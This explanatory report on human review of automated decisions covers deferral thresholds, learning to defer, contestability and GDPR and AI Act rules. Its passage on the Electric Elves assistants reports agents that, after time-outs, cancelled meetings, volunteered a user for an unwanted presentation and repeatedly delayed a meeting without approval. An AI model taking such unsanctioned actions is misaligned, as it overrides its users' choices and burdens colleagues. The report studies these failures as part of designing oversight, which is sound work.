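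The assumption that caseworkers are equally good at every kind of case is probably too generous. Applications that are hard for a model are often hard for people as well, because records are missing or the rules are unclear. Suppose human error in the hardest group is 20%. Reviewing that group alone now leaves 12 + 30 + 20 = 62 errors, compared with 50 before. That is ten fewer than under full automation, but preventing those ten takes 100 reviews, so the review is worthwhile only if preventing one error is worth more than ten reviews. If human error in that group were above 30%, the review would make decisions worse. A later section covers the evidence on how well people override a machine's recommendations.

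### Calibrated confidence and enough reviewers

The office has a confidence score rather than *m* itself, and the rule works only if that score is calibrated, meaning it matches how often the recommendations are right. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when scores come from data and are therefore inexact. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* finds that the rule doesn't give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of result.

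Small inaccuracies far from the threshold are harmless. With a threshold of 80%, the machine decides the case whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. The most damaging errors put cases on the wrong side of the threshold.

A score that is right on average can also be wrong for a particular group. Suppose 50 of the 600 easy applications come from people with irregular incomes, and the model gets eight of these wrong but only four of the other 550. The error rate for all 600 is still 2%, so a score of 98% looks well calibrated. But the rate for the 50 is 16%, twice the caseworkers' rate. At £10 a review and £200 an error, all 50 should get a review, but none does. To find the problem, the office would have to check calibration separately for people with irregular incomes.

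*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that the component that assigns cases to the human or the system must be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases each handles better. This becomes harder as the human becomes more expert, and impossible when she relies on information the system can't observe. For example, a caseworker may learn by telephone that the savings in an account belong to the applicant's mother. A score computed from the form alone could not have shown that this particular case needed a caseworker.

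The threshold also has to match the number of reviewers. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, the office's 150 hours allow 300 reviews a month, but reviewing both of the harder groups requires 400. If management leaves the threshold where it is, the backlog grows by 100 cases a month. If caseworkers review all 400 in the same hours, each case gets 22.5 minutes. If this raises their error rate from 8% to 12%, the total would be 12 + 36 + 12 = 60 errors, more than if they reviewed only the hardest 100 properly. The best use of the available hours is to review the hardest 100 and as many of the middling cases as time allows, here 200, which leaves 46 errors.

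*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model's confidence in each answer to decide whether to accept it or defer the question to human experts. The system defers when the expected cost of an error exceeds the marginal cost of review, which includes the extra waiting that one more case causes. The best threshold for deferring therefore changes with the backlog. In the paper's experiments, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts finished each question before the next one arrived, but was essential for keeping costs low when they worked more slowly. The paper assumes that the experts are always right, so it omits the human error that reduced the value of review in the worked example.

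With a moving threshold, an application with 88% confidence might get a careful review in a quiet week and an automatic refusal in a busy one. The office would struggle to justify this to an applicant refused in the busy week, though it may be the most efficient use of caseworkers' time. Reserving time to review every refusal would avoid the problem but let more wrong approvals through.

The reliability of each confidence level is also hard to learn because, as Saketos and colleagues point out, the system finds out whether an answer was right only after it defers the question and an expert deals with it. If early results make a confidence level look more reliable than it is, the system stops deferring those cases and never gets the results that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of accuracy, which sends more cases to experts until enough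 results have come back. With *K* confidence levels and *T* rounds, its worst-case excess loss over the best possible policy grows roughly in proportion to √(*KT*). Four times as many cases would thus about double the total excess and halve the excess per case. An office can get some of the same protection by reviewing a random sample of the cases that the machine decides alone. The sample can't be tiny, because at a 2% error rate, 100 reviews would find only about two errors.

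### Learning to defer

Using a single threshold assumes that caseworkers are equally good at every kind of case. Learning to defer removes this assumption by training a system to choose which cases to pass on. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the learning-to-defer problem and describes extensions to several experts. Such a system could send self-employed applicants to one caseworker and disability claims to another.

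To train such a system, the office needs past cases that include the application, a caseworker's own decision and the right answer. The system has a classifier, which recommends a result, and a rejector, which determines whether the system uses that result or passes the case to a caseworker. The training penalty counts the classifier's mistakes on the cases the system keeps and the caseworker's mistakes on the cases it passes on. This penalty is difficult to minimise directly, so most algorithms minimise an easier substitute, called a surrogate loss.

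According to Nalisnick and colleagues, when all errors are equally serious, the rejector should ideally pass a case to the human if the human is more likely to be right than the machine's most likely answer. This is the threshold rule with no penalty for review and a separate estimate of human error for each case.

The difference matters in the example where caseworkers get 20% of the hardest applications wrong. Suppose that half of these 100 lack a document, which a telephone call usually settles, so caseworkers get only 6% of them wrong. The other half involve complicated business accounts, and caseworkers get 34% of those wrong. The machine gets 30% wrong in both halves. A threshold on the machine's confidence would send all 100 to a caseworker and leave 62 errors in the month. A well-trained rejector would send only the 50 with missing documents, which would leave 60 errors (12 + 30 +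 3 + 15) and require half as many reviews.

That gain depends on a good record of how caseworkers decide when they work alone. If the "right answers" in the data are the caseworkers' own past decisions, they would always count as right in training. Their performance may also change, perhaps because a new rule confuses them or experienced colleagues leave. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses this problem. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists other risks, including overreliance on imperfect experts, unequal errors across groups of people and unclear accountability when a model and a person share decisions.

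Nalisnick and colleagues also object that if a rejector needed a full description of how both the human and the machine behave, an office could use that description to make the decisions itself and would not need the team. So learning to defer is most promising when recognising that a caseworker would do better is much easier than predicting her decision. For example, software can detect that a document is missing without being able to predict what it would contain.

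### When the person does not answer

Thresholds and learned rejectors determine which cases go to a person, but not what should happen if she doesn't reply. Scerri and colleagues met this problem in Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that ten members of a research group at the University of Southern California used heavily from June to December 2000. Each person had an assistant called Friday, which could order lunch, volunteer its user to give a presentation, or tell colleagues that its user would be late for a meeting. Asking the user whether she would attend generally got a more reliable answer than Friday's own estimate, but it interrupted her, and she might not answer in time.

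The first version of Friday learned rules from its user's past choices, including rules for when to ask before acting. If the rules required it to ask, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room not knowing whether the user was coming. The designers then added a time limit, so that Friday acted on its own after five minutes without a reply.

This helped at first, but in round-the-clock use it led to what the researchers call dramatic failures. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after the time limit forced it to choose. Another, also after a time-out, volunteered its user for a presentation he was unwilling to give, and it wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director. Both errors arose partly because the assistant had generalised too far from its training examples. In another case, an assistant delayed a single meeting almost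 50 times, five minutes at a time. It applied its learned rule correctly, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

The time limit was a poor solution because the assistant's judgement was no better after five minutes than before, and because the limit was the same in every situation. Users took about five minutes on average to answer a message on their office computer, but about an hour on a handheld device. If the chance of a reply is constant from minute to minute, as the researchers assume in their calculations, about 63% of replies at the computer would arrive within five minutes, but only 8% of those on the handheld.

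The replacement was a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that sets who decides and for how long. The simplest is to ask the user, wait five minutes and then act. A longer one is to ask, wait, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, ask again and then act. Postponing has drawbacks, but it moves the deadline and gives the user more time to reply.

To compare strategies, the researchers calculate the expected value of each. In the simplest case, where a person has control and the meeting has not been postponed, this is

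*EU* = ∫ *P*(*t*) × (*Q*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)) d*t*.

Here *P*(*t*) is the probability density of a reply at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the expected quality of the decision, and *W*(*t*) is the loss from having waited that long. Friday should therefore take control back once the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the user's judgement over its own. If the chance of a reply stays constant and the loss from waiting does not accelerate, Friday should keep waiting indefinitely. Postponing is most valuable when the chance of a reply is moderate, because the extra time is wasted if the chance is very low, and the user would have answered anyway if it is very high.

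The choice of strategy made a large difference in the researchers' estimates. For a small meeting with the user in her office, acting alone scored 14.8, asking and then acting if she didn't reply scored 41.9, and asking and waiting forever scored −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first was no better than acting alone, because the harm of keeping so many people waiting cancelled out the benefit of her answer. These scores depend on assumed penalties, so the order of the strategies is more meaningful than the exact numbers.

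The new version of Friday planned several steps ahead, heavily penalized mistaken cancellations and never postponed a meeting more than three times. Scerri and colleagues report that it repeated none of the earlier catastrophic mistakes while monitoring nearly 700 meetings. This is encouraging, but the users were the researchers' own group and nobody ran the two versions side by side. People also adapted to the assistants, with some preferring to arrive a minute or two early in case Friday treated them as late and delayed the meeting.

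In the benefits office, a similar system might ask the assigned caseworker about a doubtful refusal, wait three working days, then ask a colleague and wait two more. If neither replies, sending the refusal would repeat the mistake of the five-minute limit, since the model's confidence was low. Postponing again would be easy for the office but hard on the applicant, who would have to keep waiting, as the other participants did when Friday delayed their meeting almost 50 times. A provisional payment would allow the same extra time for review while shifting most of the burden of the delay to the office, which can also hire more reviewers.

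## Overriding, contesting, appealing and seeking recourse

Applicants don't control mode switches or review thresholds, but after a refusal they can challenge the decision or try to get a better one next time. Overriding, contesting, appealing and seeking recourse differ in who does them, what that person claims and what can change as a result, though people use the terms fairly loosely.

| Act | Who performs it | What the person claims | What can change |
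|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The caseworker | The machine's result is wrong for this case | That result |
| Contestation | The applicant, or someone acting for him | The decision, or the system behind it, is wrong or unjustified | The decision, and sometimes the data or rules behind it |
| Appeal | The applicant, through a formal procedure | The decision was wrong, so the office should decide again | The decision, within the powers of whoever hears the appeal |
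| Recourse | The applicant | His circumstances are now different | A later decision |

An appeal is one way to contest a decision. Others include phoning to point out a mistake and campaigning in a newspaper against the whole system.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, use a refused loan to explain the difference between seeking recourse and contesting a decision. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that he would not have repaid, and wants to know what to change so that he gets the loan and repays it. An applicant who contests the refusal believes he would have repaid, and wants evidence that the lender was mistaken. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse aims to change a future decision, while contestation aims to change a past one.

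Other researchers define these terms differently. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, treat recourse as one form of contestability. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) suggests that developers could implement contestability by letting users override a system's recommendations. That works if the user is also the person affected, as with a film recommendation. But in the benefits office the user is the caseworker, so an override button gives the applicant no way to object.

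### Four cases

Suppose a caseworker reverses a recommended refusal before the letter goes out, because she knows that the applicant's employer has just closed. This is an override, and the applicant may never hear of it. If she instead reverses the refusal a month later because he appealed, it is a successful appeal, though she may press the same button. The office should record the two separately, because if most corrections come from appeals, applicants are doing much of the checking that the office expects of its staff.

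In the second case, the office has recorded an applicant's monthly income as £2,100 when it is £1,200. He sends a pay slip and asks the office to correct the figure. He is contesting the decision, even if he never files a formal appeal, because he claims it was wrong when the office made it. If he did earn £2,100 at the time and lost half his hours a month later, the refusal was correct, and he should apply again.

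A bank refuses the third applicant a loan, so he seeks recourse by paying off a £3,000 debt and reapplying. Some software produces a list of changes that would reverse a model's decision. Ustun and colleagues call this list a "flipset", and it could include paying off a debt. But the software doesn't check whether the bank's information is correct. If the debt belonged to somebody else with the same name, the applicant would be spending £3,000 to fix the bank's mistake, when he should have contested the refusal.

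The last applicant objects that the benefits model uses postcodes at all, because this makes it harder for everyone in his district to get help. He is contesting the system and may not dispute his own result. An override would not answer his objection, and an appeal might not either, since the people who hear individual appeals often can't change the model. Showing him that postcodes predict eligibility accurately would not answer it either, because he thinks the office should not use them.

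*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics and found support for this broader kind of challenge. Some submitters wanted people to be able to contest a system's features, training data and decision rules. Some also proposed class actions, arguing that an AI system is more likely to affect people as members of a group than as individuals. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) sketches ways to build challenges by the public into AI governance.

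### Does a challenge require adjustable automation?

One argument for letting applicants adjust the level of automation is that a challenge is pointless unless somebody can reconsider the decision, and full automation removes that person. An applicant who wants to contest an automated refusal therefore needs a way to lower the level of automation in their case, for example by requesting human review.

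If the recorded income is wrong, the office can correct it and run the model again, as Huang and Grote suggest a bank should do with a mistaken record. So the argument is wrong to assume that only a person can reconsider a decision, at least for mistakes of this kind. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) goes further and argues that machines could also assess the grounds people give for a challenge.

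However, running a model again repeats any mistake in the model itself. Most such models also accept only a fixed set of inputs, so they cannot take account of an unexpected fact, such as that the savings in an applicant's account belong to his mother. A language model could read his explanation, but he would then have a second automated decision to contest. The case for a human reviewer is fairly strong for mistakes like these.

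People can still be involved in the procedure when the first decision is fully automated. The office could send all 1,000 letters automatically and employ two people only to hear challenges. At level 5, a caseworker has already approved the refusal, so an applicant who asks for "a human" might have the file sent back to the same caseworker. The applicant needs someone else to look at it afresh, which depends more on the reviewer's independence than on the level of automation. Two academics argued in the Australian consultation that people should have a right to human review even if a human made the final decision with an AI system's help.

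Lowering the level of automation may also achieve little. Some submissions that Lyons and colleagues read warned that human reviewers get tired, complacent or biased. One bank added that a human's second decision may not be reproducible, so two applicants with the same facts could get different results. If the reviewer confirms every refusal, applicants wait longer for the same answer.

Even a perfect review of one case leaves a faulty rule in place. Suppose the model uses postcodes and, as a result, refuses 40 eligible people a month. Ten of them ask for a review, and the reviewer corrects all ten refusals. After a year, 120 people have their benefit and 360 are still wrongly without it. The office would do much better to notice that successful challenges keep coming from the same district and change the model.

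The argument therefore supports giving applicants access to an independent person with enough time and authority only when correcting the record and rerunning the model would not settle the matter. Applicants who object to the rule itself need a different route.

### Designing systems that people can contest

Several researchers have proposed making systems easier to challenge from the beginning, instead of only adding an appeal procedure at the end. Hirsch and colleagues (2017) worked on a system that evaluates how psychotherapists deliver therapy. As Lyons and colleagues summarise it, they proposed four strategies:

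- test the model to improve its accuracy
- make results understandable with explanations, confidence scores and a way to trace each output
- train the users
- monitor the system for problems that affect many cases

The therapist in this example is both an expert user and the person the system judges. Because she was in the room, she can often recognise a mistaken assessment, and she can record her disagreement on screen. A benefits applicant has neither her training nor access to the screen. The strategies would still help the caseworker check a recommendation, but the applicant benefits only if the caseworker uses them on his behalf.

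In what Almada (2019) calls "contestability by design", a representative sample of the people affected would help design the system, which should reveal some problems before anyone needs to appeal. The system would also give each person information about the decision and a way to contest it, perhaps on the same screen. Involving people in the design answers the postcode objection better than individual review does, since people from the district could object before the office refused anyone. But they could not anticipate every error, and someone would still have to decide whether to accept their objection.

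Lyons and colleagues describe the procedure that follows a decision. The applicant must learn that the office has made a decision and that he can contest it. He needs an explanation to judge whether a challenge is worthwhile, a clear way to request a review, and a review that produces a new decision. The procedure can fail if any of these steps is missing, since even an excellent appeals team can't help an applicant who doesn't know it exists.

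Before people can challenge an algorithmic decision, someone has to settle what they may contest, who may do so on their behalf, who is accountable and who carries out the review. The submissions differed on who should carry out the review. The organisation that made the decision is often best placed to reverse it, but an outside body is more independent. Courts are also independent, but they are expensive and slow. Most submissions came from companies and academics, so they are better evidence of what organisations expect than of what applicants want.

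*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) offers the most detailed of these proposals, a design framework drawn from the existing literature. It defines contestable systems as open and responsive to human intervention throughout their life cycle, with an established procedure connecting decision subjects to the people who control the system. The framework has five features and six development practices. A poster of the same title (Alfrink, 2022) lists the features as built-in safeguards, interactive controls, explanations, requests for intervention, and tools for scrutiny.

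Interactive controls are the feature closest to adjustable automation. Staff can use them to correct or override a decision, and decision subjects can use them to contest one. A benefits office could claim to have the feature after giving controls only to its caseworkers, so an auditor should ask who can use each control and what happens when they do. An applicant whose "disagree" button only adds a note to his file has much less power than a caseworker who can override the decision. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) also points out that nobody had validated the framework and that practitioners lacked examples of how to apply it.

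### What information shows that a decision is wrong?

All these accounts hold that people need some explanation to contest a decision, but they are much less specific about what the explanation should contain. Freiesleben and colleagues try to work this out by defining exactly what can go wrong.

In the benefits office, let *y* be 1 if an applicant is really eligible and 0 if he is not. A decision that matches *y* is what the paper calls normatively correct. The office can't observe *y* directly, so it relies on details such as income and rent. Let *x* be the applicant's true details and *p*(*x*) the true probability that someone with those details is eligible. If the office has chosen to approve people whenever this probability is above a threshold *τ*, the epistemically correct decision is to

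approve if *p*(*x*) > *τ*.

The office has only recorded details, *z*, and a model's estimate of the probability, *q*. Its actual decision is to

approve if *q*(*z*) > *τ*.

The decision can therefore be wrong because the record is wrong (*z* differs from *x*), because the model is wrong (*q* differs from *p*), or because the form left out a fact that would have changed the result. A decision is "correct" here if it meets the office's own standards. The paper sets aside ethical objections to those standards, such as a complaint about postcodes.

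The paper then examines three common ways to explain a model's result. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "you would have been approved if your income had been £10 a month lower". A refused applicant may feel that two people whose incomes differ by £10 should get the same result. Even if he is right, this shows only that the model is wrong about one of them, and its mistake may have been to approve the imaginary person with £10 less. His intuition may also be mistaken, since some rules have sharp limits, such as lending to someone aged 18 but not to someone aged 17.

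LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes small changes to a case, records how the model's estimate changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. This shows roughly whether each detail raises or lowers the estimate. In one of the paper's examples, asking for a larger loan makes approval more likely, which seems backwards. But a strange estimate may not affect the decision. If the threshold is 50% and the model estimates 20% when the true figure is 30%, the lender should refuse either way.

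A third method, Anchors, looks for conditions under which nearly all similar cases get the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that it, too, can show only that there is an error somewhere among similar cases. Most models make some errors, so an applicant who shows this gives the office little reason to reverse its refusal of his own application.

They propose three kinds of evidence that could be more useful. One is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the office trains 100 models in the same way, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random numbers used to start the training, and all perform about equally well. For one applicant, 70 recommend refusal and 30 recommend approval. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about him, so a model picked at random from the set had at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

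This is useful because it does not require anyone to know the right answer. Disagreement of 30% is a good reason to have a person look at the case, but not obviously a good reason to reverse the refusal. Agreement is not very reassuring either, since all 100 models could have learned the same mistake from the same records. The argument also holds only if the office has no good reason to think its chosen model is better than the others.

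An applicant can challenge a refusal more directly when it was based on wrong details. The office shows him the record it used, and he proves that his income was £1,200. If the model approves him with that figure, the refusal was wrong by the office's own standards. The paper also recommends letting people run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs to find out whether a disputed figure affected the decision.

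Finally, the applicant may offer evidence that the model did not consider. If software flags a student for cheating, the student might produce earlier drafts and handwritten notes. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, on average, decisions that make the best use of extra evidence are wrong no more often than decisions made without it. The result may not hold as well for real challenges, because applicants will mostly send evidence that helps them and the reviewer has to allow for that. Usually no model can weigh the new evidence, so the applicant has to persuade a person. This is a better reason for human review than the general claim that every challenge needs a human.

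### The case for counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations are easy to produce, they don't require access to a model's internal workings, and most people can understand them. Huang and Grote cite psychological research suggesting that children learn between the ages of five and twelve to reason about how the past could have gone differently. Wachter and colleagues, whose 2017 paper popularised counterfactual explanations in machine learning, argued that such explanations help people contest decisions by revealing which facts mattered.

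Counterfactual explanations are most convincing when the decision depended on a fact the organisation should not have used. If an applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he doesn't have to show that the employer misjudged his ability, because the explanation is itself evidence of discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues' result does not count against this use, because it concerns whether a decision is mistaken by the decision maker's own standards.

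Huang and Grote also set a lower standard for explanations, requiring only information good enough to trigger a review, not information good enough to overturn a decision. This seems right for most applicants, who can't be expected to prove their case before anyone has looked at it.

Yet they are quite pessimistic, because the applicant needs the right counterfactual and may not get it. In one of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. If the bank tells her that a lower ratio would have got her the loan, she can calculate her own ratio and discover the mistake. If it tells her that a larger deposit would have been enough, she learns nothing about the error. Showing her the record would be easier and more reliable.

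In another example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that he is vegan. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets often contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. To use the explanation to challenge the prediction, he has to know about iron in vegan diets, anaemia and his own disorder, and see how they are connected.

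Discrimination can also be hard to find. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her sex or only her race were different, but accept her if both were. Discovering this requires testing both changes together. With three forbidden characteristics there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023, even if each characteristic has only one alternative value. An organisation that chooses which explanations to send could easily leave out the embarrassing ones.

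Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model their own questions, several times. A job applicant who suspects that a personality test counted against him could check that directly, without waiting for the employer to mention it. The number of questions must be limited, because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. People would also need advisers who know the law, the subject and the model. Huang and Grote call them case workers, but unlike the caseworkers in the benefits office, they would help the applicant build his challenge. This would probably make explanations much more useful, but it would lose most of the convenience that made counterfactuals attractive.

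### Challenging one reason at a time

Some researchers would instead build systems from reasons that people can dispute individually. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) represents a decision as a network of arguments that support or attack one another. Each argument has a strength, and each link has a weight between 0 and 1. In the paper's film recommendation example, the acting and the themes support the overall rating, and particular actors support the judgement about the acting.

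A reason's contribution is its strength multiplied by the weight of its link. In a benefits decision, for example, "his income is irregular" might have a strength of 0.6 and count against eligibility with a weight of 0.5, which gives 0.3. An applicant could accept that his income is irregular but argue that the weight should be halved, which would reduce the contribution to 0.15. This objection is more precise than "the decision is wrong", and the office could immediately check whether accepting it would change the result.

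Yin and colleagues' algorithm searches for changes to the weights that produce a desired result. This is harmless when people adjust film recommendations to their own taste. In a benefits decision, however, weights that would approve an applicant aren't necessarily reasonable, and somebody would have to decide whether to apply them to everyone else. The researchers tested the method only on artificial networks, so their results are not yet evidence that people can contest real decisions this way.

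### What decision subjects ask for

Most of these proposals come from researchers' ideas of what people would need, but Yurrita and colleagues, mainly at Delft University of Technology, asked potential decision subjects directly. In July and August 2023 they held online interviews of about an hour with 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays. Nine of the homes were in the Netherlands, seven in Spain, and the rest in the United States, Portugal, Germany and Canada. They chose seven people with low knowledge of AI, seven with medium and seven with high.

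The scenario was based on a system that Amsterdam had designed but had not deployed as of January 2024. When someone reported a possible illegal holiday rental, a model would estimate how likely the report was to be right, and officials would decide whether to investigate. Participants read a short news item about such a system in their own city. They then received a realistic letter accusing them of an illegal rental, warning of a possible penalty of up to €21,750 and giving them six weeks to object by telephone. Finally, they saw an information sheet about the system, which included how much each detail had added to their risk score, such as 3.87 for the street code.

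All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and they could not tell from the list of numbers. They wanted a concrete reason they could respond to, such as a missing permit. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one said. This fits the criticism of common explanation methods quite well, although the study tested only one kind of explanation.

The other information participants wanted depended on how much they knew about AI. Those who knew little were mostly uninterested in how the model worked, because they didn't see how they could use the information. Those with medium knowledge asked about the data, with bias and privacy in mind. Those who had worked on fairness in AI also wanted to question how the developers had built the model. A single long technical document would therefore be useless to many recipients. Almost all participants wanted information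 that was short, clear and relevant to their own case, and one suggested starting with a diagram of the case and leaving the details to the end.

Participants generally preferred a human reviewer, who they thought could deal with unclear situations and change the result. They wanted this person to listen to them, and many wanted someone who also understood AI. Many also asked for help from an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, much as Huang and Grote propose. They thought people should act together to challenge the system itself, partly because a group could compare cases and notice repeated mistakes. They also considered it unfair that innocent people should have to correct the system's errors at all. One participant wanted employees to contest the AI before sending any letter, which would make the caseworker's override the main protection and the applicant's challenge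 a backup.

The participants were responding to an imaginary accusation, and people who really face a large fine might behave differently. All the participants had university degrees and a home they could rent out. Benefits applicants may have less time, money and confidence, so they might need more help than this group asked for. The study also can't show whether meeting these needs would make decisions more accurate or seem fairer. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) follows the interviews with experiments on perceived fairness.

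The participants were generally willing to let an algorithm make the first decision if a person would review any challenge. Yurrita and colleagues warn that public bodies may lack the staff for these reviews. If automation in the benefits office freed the 150 hours a month that a caseworker spent approving letters, and 60 of the 300 people refused each month contested the decision, a reviewer could spend two and a half hours on each challenge. That is enough time to talk to the applicant and check his records, but management would have to keep those hours for reviews. The other 240 people would get no review, whether they agreed with the refusal or didn't know how to contest it.

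## Human review on request in law and practice

Managers and caseworkers can change the level of automation for many cases at once. Applicants can usually change it only for their own case, and only if the law allows it. They may be able to opt out of the automated process before the decision, or ask a person to review the result afterwards.

An opt-out suits someone who objects to any automated decision about him, because he can appeal only after one has been made. But opting out may also expose him to more mistakes. In the earlier threshold example, it would raise the risk of a mistake from 2% to 8% for most people with easy applications, while halving it for the 50 with irregular incomes. An applicant can't choose sensibly unless the office tells him roughly how accurate the model is for people like him.

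With an appeal, an applicant can wait for the automated decision and act only if it goes against him. If the model approves him, he keeps the advantages of automation. After a wrongful refusal, however, he may go without money during the appeal, and he gets no review unless he asks for one.

### Who can ask for a review?

The main laws differ in which of these options they offer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, and the UK has its own amended version. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and its Platform Work Directive protects people who work through apps, such as couriers. California has rules on automated decisions by businesses.

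| Law | Who can trigger a review | Which decisions | What the reviewer must be able to do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The person affected | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Hear the person's view and change the result | No right to a review if a human took a meaningful part |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | The person affected | Much the same | Much the same | Ministers can define meaningful human involvement |
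| AI Act, Articles 14 and 86 | The overseer; the person affected can demand only an explanation | Decisions that use high-risk systems | Understand, override and stop the system | Most duties start in December 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive | The worker | Decisions that an automated system takes or supports | Explain the decision and correct it | Applies only to platform work |
| California's rules | The consumer, including a worker or job applicant | Significant decisions without human involvement | Interpret the output and change the result | Exceptions for some uses in hiring, admissions and work allocation |

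### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to" fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Lawyers disagreed about whether this prohibits such decisions or only lets people object to them. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) stress in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* that the answer has far-reaching consequences. Unlike a right to object, a prohibition protects even applicants who have never heard of Article 22.

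The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), chose the first reading in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected does not invoke it. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

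The right to request human review matters mainly when an exception applies. The organisation must then let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 states these rights only for decisions based on contract or consent, but under CJEU case law, a law that authorises automated decisions must provide at least the same rights. If consent is the only basis for the decision, the person can effectively opt out by withholding it. But if a bank can show that automation is necessary for the contract, the applicant has to wait for the decision and then ask for a review.

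The SCHUFA case also dealt with a simple way to avoid these duties, which is to split the decision between two organisations. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she said were wrong. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

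The court accepted the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It held that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the score plays such a determining role. Otherwise, OQ might have had no way to get the score explained. SCHUFA could have refused because it had made no decision, and the lender could not have explained the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

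This seems right for a bank that refuses almost everyone below a certain score without looking further. It is harder to apply to a bank that reads every file and still refuses 95% of people with low scores, since frequent agreement with the score doesn't by itself show undue deference. The court set no percentage, and it relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders draw on the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

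If the benefits office bought its scores from an outside firm and nearly always followed them, the firm could itself be making automated decisions. It would then have to qualify for one of the three exceptions and give applicants meaningful information about the logic involved.

The court said more about that information in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), which began when a woman was refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. She was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

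### Plans to loosen the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also make the contract exception easier to use, because automation could count as necessary even if a person could make the same decision. At present, an applicant can argue that a bank doesn't need to automate loan decisions because its staff could make them.

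National governments in the Council of the EU have disagreed with the Commission on part of this. An early Council draft appeared to remove the changes to the structure of Article 22, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the removal. A later Council draft from June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), again describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but its explanatory text also allows a company to automate a contract decision that a human could have made.

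That would keep the right to a review but allow more decisions in which the applicant has to ask for one. The Council approved its position on 21 October 2026, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The Council has to negotiate with the European Parliament, which had not yet adopted its own position. Until the changes take effect, the existing Article 22 applies.

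### The UK allows automation first

The UK has already made a larger change. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) with four new articles, which have been in force since February 2026. Organisations may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people, provided they tell those people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

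The old restrictions now apply mainly to sensitive data, such as health information. An organisation can use such data in a fully automated decision only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law provides a basis and there is also a substantial public interest. The benefits office could therefore let software refuse an ordinary claim because the applicant's income was too high, but it would need a stronger justification to let software refuse a disability claim that relied on medical records.

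A decision is fully automated under the new rules if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can also make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. If they decided that a brief check counts, many applicants would lose the right to a proper review even though the safeguards had not changed.

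### The AI Act gives the override to staff

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority. Systems that help decide who gets public benefits, loans or jobs can be high-risk.

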